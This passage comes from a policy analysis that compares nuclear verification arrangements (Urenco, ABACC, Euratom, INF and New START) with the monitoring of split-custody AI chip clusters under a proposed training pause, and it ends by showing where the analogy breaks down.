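The parties would also have to trust the commission. Friedman argues that Plan A can't be truly "trustless", because governments would still depend on declarations, standards of evidence and the bodies that settle disputes. He recommends starting with narrow obligations and having third parties resolve disputes. A register of chips would be a reasonable first step, since states could see how the commission handles small discrepancies before relying on it in a crisis.

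If A refused to release its license list, the commission couldn't seize it, but could publish what the other records showed and report the refusal. If the agreement made refusing a breach, B could hold A responsible for that breach without first proving who had taken the chips.

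## Did shared custody help to verify nuclear agreements?

Shared custody gave some governments a closer view of nuclear plants, but it never replaced outside inspectors. The closest case to split custody is Urenco, a company that enriches uranium in Britain, Germany and the Netherlands under the joint supervision of their governments. That supervision didn't stop a contractor's employee from taking centrifuge designs to Pakistan in the 1970s. Under other arrangements, neighbors or rivals inspected each other, but each country kept its own material and weapons.

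| Arrangement | Who holds the material or hardware | Who inspects | Outside inspection |
|---|---|---|---|
| Urenco | Each partner country, as host of a plant | International inspectors, with some visits by the partners | Continued alongside the partners' oversight |
| ABACC (Brazil and Argentina) | Each country holds its own | Inspectors from the other country, and the IAEA | Continued, with some shared work |
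| Euratom (European Union) | Companies and states, though the Community legally owns some of the material | Euratom and the IAEA | Continued, with less duplication |
| INF treaty and New START | Each side held its own missiles | The other side | No third party took part |

### The argument for joint plants

Natural uranium contains about 0.7 percent uranium-235, the form that sustains a chain reaction. Enrichment raises that share to around 3.5 percent for most power reactors and about 93 percent for weapons. Most modern enrichment plants use centrifuges, which spin uranium gas to separate heavier atoms from lighter ones. Since the same machines can make fuel or bomb material, other countries want to know what a plant is producing.

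In 2004, the head of the IAEA, Mohamed ElBaradei, asked a group of experts whether countries should run such plants together. Their report, *Multilateral Approaches to the Nuclear Fuel Cycle* (2005), argues that partners in a joint plant scrutinize each other. A host that wanted to divert uranium would have to do it in front of colleagues from other countries. If it expelled them and ran the plant alone, which the experts call breakout, everyone would know. One joint plant could also replace several national ones, so inspectors with a fixed budget could watch each site more carefully.

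Split custody doesn't have the benefit of fewer sites, because it turns one cluster into several. The argument about colleagues applies only if the hosts' own staff work where they can see what the operator is doing. A host that supplies only land and electricity gains little in this way.

The experts also say that a multinational staff makes diversion less likely only if its members don't collude. They add that if the host is new to the technology, a joint plant could help it build a secret one, because its engineers would learn the process and its companies would have an excuse to buy the parts. Traces of enriched uranium from the declared plant could hide traces from the secret one. The more partners have access to the technology, the more likely it is to spread.

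Eurodif, a French-led enrichment company, avoided that last danger. France, Italy, Spain, Belgium and Iran paid for a plant in France, but only France had access to the technology, so Iran could invest in the plant without learning how to build another. But the partners had to rely on France's confidential assessment of any new technology. Similarly, a country hosting an AI cluster under this arrangement would have to rely on the company's word about what was in the sealed racks on its territory.

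The IAEA experts concluded that joint plants would complement international inspection. At most, the IAEA might reduce its own effort at these plants. The experts also thought that partners would need mutual trust to set up and run one. Rivals in a pause agreement would lack that trust. The experts' report supports the idea of peer scrutiny, but it lists advantages and drawbacks without measuring how often partners catch each other's violations, so it doesn't show how well such scrutiny works.

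### How Urenco's governments share control

Britain, the Netherlands and West Germany signed the Treaty of Almelo in March 1970. The treaty, published in the official Dutch treaty series as *Overeenkomst tussen het Koninkrijk der Nederlanden, de Bondsrepubliek Duitsland* (Tractatenblad, 1970), bans the joint companies from making weapons-grade uranium for nuclear weapons. A Joint Committee with one representative from each government decides questions about inspection, secrecy, exports and the location of major plants, and the companies must carry out its orders.

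All of the committee's decisions must be unanimous, so a government under suspicion can veto a finding against itself. The treaty allows disputes to go to arbitration, but any other party can block this on security grounds. According to Urenco, the committee has no role in day-to-day operations. Governments use it to settle policy, and its members do not monitor the centrifuges at the plant.

The treaty relied mostly on outside inspectors for verification. Euratom's system covered the Dutch and German sites, as did any inspections that a party had agreed with the IAEA. Britain hadn't yet joined Euratom, so its government kept its own accounts of nuclear material. The partners could exchange visits to check that all these procedures were working, which was the closest the treaty came to letting them verify each other.

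International inspection of centrifuge plants has to keep the machines' design from the inspectors, because the owners don't want outsiders to study it and the inspectorates don't want their own staff to learn how to build centrifuges. For plants that enrich uranium to 5 percent or less, the IAEA report describes a compromise. Inspectors routinely measure the uranium outside the centrifuge halls. They also enter the halls at short notice to look around, measure radiation, check seals and collect dust, which would contain telltale particles if the plant had enriched uranium beyond the declared level.

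There is no publicly known case of anyone diverting uranium from a Urenco plant to a weapons program. But the partner governments and the inspectors were both watching, so this record doesn't show how much the partners contributed. More than 50 years after the governments began supervising each other, Urenco opened a center to help the IAEA improve its methods and verify centrifuge plants independently.

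The partners also depend on each other for expertise. Since Urenco reorganized in 1993, it has concentrated plant design in Britain, centrifuge manufacturing in the Netherlands, and research in Germany. A government could leave the treaty with a year's notice and keep its existing plant running, but it would struggle to make new centrifuges. The experts thought this division of skills, combined with close oversight and effective inspection, could make breakout extremely difficult.

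An AI host would be in a similar position if it depended on others for replacement chips. B could seize its site and train a model there for some time, but it couldn't easily expand the site or replace chips as they failed. This dependence would limit a long violation much more than a short one, but a short one may be enough to break a pause.

### Khan and the centrifuge designs

Abdul Qadeer Khan, a Pakistani metallurgist, joined a Dutch subcontractor on the centrifuge project in 1972. According to *Part 1* (2021), which summarizes a British archive file, a misunderstanding let him work on secret documents that his clearance didn't cover. He spent 16 days translating papers about a German centrifuge that the Dutch planned to produce at Almelo. He was also allowed to take documents home, where his wife helped translate them, and somebody saw him in the production area with a writing pad.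 His employer took him off the project in 1975 after concerns arose, and he returned to Pakistan that year.

*Project Butter Factory* (Slijper, 2007) links the German design to the faster of two centrifuges that Pakistan developed. The technology later spread to Iran, Libya and North Korea. Khan might have stolen Dutch designs even without the partnership, but he could get at the German papers because the countries were sharing their work, which left one partner's secrets exposed to another's poor security.

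The rules should have prevented this. The energy minister Norman Lamont told Britain's Parliament that nobody from a fourth country could see confidential information without the Joint Committee's approval (Hansard, 1979). The Dutch never asked for approval for Khan. They also didn't tell the committee when he left for Pakistan, and reported the apparent breach only long afterward. According to the archive file, a security officer had to retire for failing to inform the committee.

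The committee normally met about four times a year, so it would have held around 14 regular meetings between Khan's departure and April 1979, when press reports led Britain to ask for a full account. The three governments had agreed on common security rules, but each enforced them on its own territory. The British and German representatives could question their Dutch colleague, but they had no independent way to know there was anything to ask about.

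It is less clear whether the Dutch were hiding the breach or hadn't understood it. Tam Dalyell, the member of Parliament who called the debate, complained that people in the Netherlands had kept quiet for "four long years". The archive file suggests that the gravity of Khan's actions became known only in 1979, and that officials may not have seen Pakistan as a proliferation risk in the mid-1970s. When asked about the delay, Margaret Thatcher said that Dutch investigators had examined how far officials understood the significance of what Khan was doing (Hansard, 1980).

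Slijper, who campaigns against the arms trade, believes that Dutch and foreign intelligence services knew what was happening from the beginning. He reports that Ruud Lubbers, a former Dutch prime minister, said the Americans twice told the Dutch not to arrest Khan. If this is right, it resembles the nuclear cases that Carnegie and Carson studied, in which a government knew about a violation and chose not to expose it. Having more partners would not have helped much if the best-informed ones preferred not to speak up.

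The delay may have helped Pakistan buy equipment. A suspected front company allegedly bought inverters, which control the speed of centrifuge motors, from a factory in England and sent them to Pakistan. Inverters have many ordinary uses, and Britain began to control exports of the relevant types only in November 1978. Dalyell argued that officials might have recognized the purpose of such orders sooner if the Dutch had warned them about Khan. This seems plausible, because an order that looks innocent on its own may look suspicious to someone who knows the buyer has centrifuge designs.

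Outside inspectors were unlikely to catch Khan because they were accounting for uranium and he was taking information. An AI agreement that covered chip counts but not access to model weights would have the same gap. The partners responded to Khan's theft by requiring regular reports to the Joint Committee on how each country was applying the security rules. But once they had built a plant in a country, they depended on that country's security. Thatcher rejected a suggestion to move the plant out of the Netherlands, telling Parliament in January 1980 that this "would not be appropriate or feasible" (Hansard (1980)).

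Even the investigation stayed mostly secret. The other governments received the Dutch report in confidence, and the Dutch parliament got a version in February 1980, as Hansard (1980) records. The original report, the Bos working group's *Investigative report Kahn-affair (1979)* (2005), became public only in December 2005.

### A partner's own military program

Urenco's partners may also have little power over a host that openly wants to use the technology for itself. In June 2026, the company announced that Britain had asked it to help produce reactor fuel for defense. British submarines run on weapons-grade uranium, so the project would produce material suitable for bombs, even if nobody intended to use it that way.

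The International Panel on Fissile Materials' *United Kingdom asks Urenco to support its military enrichment program* (2026) examines whether the partners could refuse the request. The Treaty of Almelo bans the joint companies from making weapons-grade uranium for weapons, but not for submarines. It restricts commercial use of the centrifuges outside the partnership but does not expressly limit a separate, non-commercial military plant. The Joint Committee has no explicit power to deny centrifuges to a member. However, Urenco and the French firm Orano equally own the company that makes the centrifuges, and the Dutch, German or French side could vote there against supplying them.

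The Dutch government has indicated that it won't object to the project. It told its parliament that Urenco is obliged to cooperate and that Britain's plans contribute to the security of the Netherlands and its allies. Germany had made no public statement when the International Panel on Fissile Materials wrote about the project. The panel expects the project to go ahead, probably at a separate British plant.

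The request doesn't violate the treaty, so verification hasn't failed, but it shows how much depends on the treaty's wording. If a pause agreement banned commercial training on the shared cluster but didn't cover work for a host's armed forces, the other hosts might see that work begin and have no legal grounds to stop it.

### Neighbors as inspectors

Brazil and Argentina built up their nuclear programs as rivals, and both developed enrichment outside full international inspection. Relations improved in the 1980s as civilian governments replaced military ones, and the two presidents visited each other's enrichment plants. In 1991, the countries set up the Brazilian-Argentine Agency for Accounting and Control of Nuclear Materials (ABACC), which uses inspectors from each country to check the other's sites.

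Neither country holds the other's material, so this is mutual inspection without shared custody. It is also fairly cheap. Most of the roughly 100 inspectors have regular jobs in their own countries' nuclear organizations, and ABACC calls on them for particular missions. They know the technology well and have a national interest in inspecting carefully.

Also in 1991, Brazil, Argentina and ABACC signed an agreement with the IAEA that covers all of the two countries' nuclear material. The IAEA has to take account of ABACC's work and avoid unnecessary duplication, but it makes its own measurements and reaches its own conclusions. This protects other countries if Brazil and Argentina overlook each other's violations.

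The IAEA's independence has caused friction. In 2004, Brazil wouldn't let IAEA inspectors see the centrifuges in full at a new plant in Resende, to protect their design. The two sides eventually agreed to give inspectors a more limited view. Inspections by Argentina, a former rival, hadn't removed the conflict between transparency and secrecy.

ABACC is the best precedent for using rivals as monitors, and no diversion of material in either country has come to light since it began. But the presidents had visited the sensitive plants and decided to end the rivalry before they created the agency. Mutual inspection may have helped to preserve the trust they had already built, but it might not have been able to create that trust. In the four-country example, A and B would need the inspections to work while they were still competing.

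### Dividing the work between Euratom and the IAEA

Euratom, which six European states founded in 1957, separates ownership from custody more sharply than Urenco does. Its treaty makes it the legal owner of enriched uranium and plutonium in civilian use, while companies and states hold the material and have the right to use it.

Euratom also runs inspections, because legal ownership doesn't show where the material is. A safeguards agreement reproduced by Law Insider lists Euratom's main tools: technical descriptions of each plant, operating records, visits by Community officials and a system of sanctions.

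The system failed to stop one large diversion. In 1968, about 200 tonnes of uranium ore concentrate left Antwerp on a ship called the Scheersberg A, supposedly bound for Italy, and apparently ended up in Israel. Dalyell brought up this case, known as the Plumbat affair, in the debate about Khan. Euratom noticed from its records that the cargo had never arrived, but only months later, and it had no police force to find the uranium.

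During negotiations over the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty in the 1960s, the Soviet Union objected that Euratom inspections would amount to allies inspecting themselves. The compromise kept Euratom's inspectors and added the IAEA's. An AI agreement would face the same objection if A and its ally C verified each other's sites and asked B to accept the results.

Euratom and the IAEA inspected the same plants, so their inspectors sometimes duplicated each other's work. In 1992, the two organizations agreed on a "New Partnership Approach", under which one inspector would carry out a task for both wherever possible, and they would share instruments, laboratory work and training. The IAEA could then use fewer inspection days in the Community, but each organization still had to reach its own conclusions about whether any material was missing.

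This is probably the most useful nuclear lesson for split custody. If all four hosts trusted the same meter, they could take one set of readings and analyze it separately. That would save much of the duplicated work that, in Gan's example, could make a pause too expensive to start. But the savings depend on trust in the instrument and in whoever installs it. Euratom and the IAEA had a long history of working together, but A and B would probably insist on at least some measurements of their own.

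### Rivals at the factory gate

The United States and the Soviet Union verified large cuts in their nuclear forces without shared custody. The Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty of 1987 banned their ground-launched missiles with ranges between 500 and 5,500 kilometers. By mid-1991, the two countries had destroyed 2,692 missiles with each other's inspectors present.

Each side could also keep up to 30 resident inspectors outside one factory. The Americans lived at Votkinsk, about 1,000 kilometers east of Moscow, and the Soviets at Magna, Utah. The Votkinsk factory had assembled the SS-20, which the treaty banned, and still produced the SS-25, a longer-range missile that the treaty allowed. The two missiles' first stages looked much alike. Inspectors at the gate measured vehicles and containers large enough to hold a banned missile. Up to eight times a year, they could have a missile's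 canister opened, and they later used an X-ray machine to look inside.

Thirty resident inspectors is close to the 29 people in the earlier staffing estimate for a 250-megawatt AI site. But the inspectors at Votkinsk didn't need to know what happened on the factory floor, because a finished missile had to leave through the gate. A finished AI model can leave through a cable or on a small drive, or be used without leaving the building. Guards at the gate of an AI site could stop chips from leaving, but they would learn almost nothing about training.

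Short-notice visits covered the other declared sites. Each side could make 20 a year for the first three years, 15 a year for the next five, and 10 a year for the last five, or 185 in all. These inspections and the posts at the factories ended in 2001, although the ban continued. The United States later accused Russia of testing a banned cruise missile, relying on its own intelligence because it no longer had the right to inspect under the treaty. Russia denied the accusation, and the United States left the treaty in 2019.

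New START, which entered into force in 2011, limited each side to 1,550 deployed strategic warheads under the treaty's counting rules. It had no resident inspectors but allowed each side up to 18 on-site inspections a year, ten at bases with deployed weapons and eight at places such as storage sites. Every missile had a unique identifier, and the two governments exchanged data and notified each other when weapons moved. Inspectors could therefore check a small sample of a detailed declaration, such as the number of warheads on one missile.

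The United States and Russia carried out 328 inspections under New START before the pandemic halted them in March 2020, close to the maximum of 36 a year between them. Russia refused to let inspections resume in 2022 and suspended its participation in the treaty the next year, and the treaty expired in February 2026. Russia's refusal is the strongest point in the nuclear record in favor of split custody, because A couldn't shut B out of a data center on B's territory the way Russia kept American inspectors out of its bases.

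Neither side would have accepted shared custody of missiles, which would have meant storing some of its arsenal in the other's country. Verification worked well enough without it for as long as both sides wanted the treaty to work. Infrequent visits were also enough because missiles and their bases are large, satellites can watch them, and rebuilding an arsenal takes time. If monitors were allowed 18 visits a year across the four AI sites, they could visit each site about every 81 days, but a training run could pass the limit in MIRI's draft agreement in about four hours.

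### Where the comparison with AI fails

Nuclear inspectors can weigh the thing they are trying to control. They compare what a plant should contain with what it does contain:

material unaccounted for = opening stock + arrivals − departures − closing stock

If a plant starts the month with 1,000 kilograms of uranium, receives 200 and ships 150, it should have 1,050 left. If inspectors find 1,045, then 5 kilograms are unaccounted for, though some of that may be measurement error. Inspectors can then seal the containers, and an intact seal is good evidence that nobody has touched the contents.

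The same sum works for counting chips, as it did for the 2,000 missing from the site in D, but not for tracking what they compute. The 180,000 chips there provide about 130 million chip-hours in a 30-day month, but used chip-hours leave no stock to measure at the end of the month. Sealing a chip in place can show that it hasn't moved, but a chip used all month for forbidden training looks the same as one used to answer customers' questions.

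Enrichment also leaves physical evidence. Long after a plant has enriched uranium, inspectors can find particles of it in dust and measure how far it was enriched. A training run leaves logs and weights, which the operator can delete, alter or copy elsewhere. To learn what a cluster did last month, monitors would need to have recorded evidence at the time, with power meters, network taps or similar devices.

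For most civilian plants, the enrichment level clearly separates lawful from unlawful work. A plant that declares 5 percent and produces 90 percent is in violation. AI chips have no such measurement, and a pause may allow some training. The British submarine program is the closest nuclear equivalent, because its fuel is also bomb material. The International Panel on Fissile Materials notes that Britain would need some way to prove that it wasn't diverting the material to weapons. An AI company would need to prove every day that it wasn't diverting its chips to prohibited training.

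Nuclear inspectors also usually have more time to detect a violation. The IAEA experts estimated that an existing enrichment plant could take as little as a few months to produce enough highly enriched uranium for one bomb, or less if it started with partly enriched uranium. Uranium enriched to 3.5 percent for reactor fuel has already had six-tenths of the work that weapons-grade uranium needs, and uranium enriched to 20 percent has had nine-tenths. An AI company could similarly save work by starting from a finished model that the pause allowed it to keep, but it could switch its chips to forbidden training the same day.

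Hidden sites are the one area where AI may be easier to monitor than nuclear material, at least for the largest training runs. The experts thought that the centrifuges needed to make material for one bomb would fit in a large office conference room, and that most industrialized countries could build such a plant if cost didn't matter. A frontier training run still needs tens of thousands of chips and as much electricity as a town, though better algorithms may reduce both requirements.
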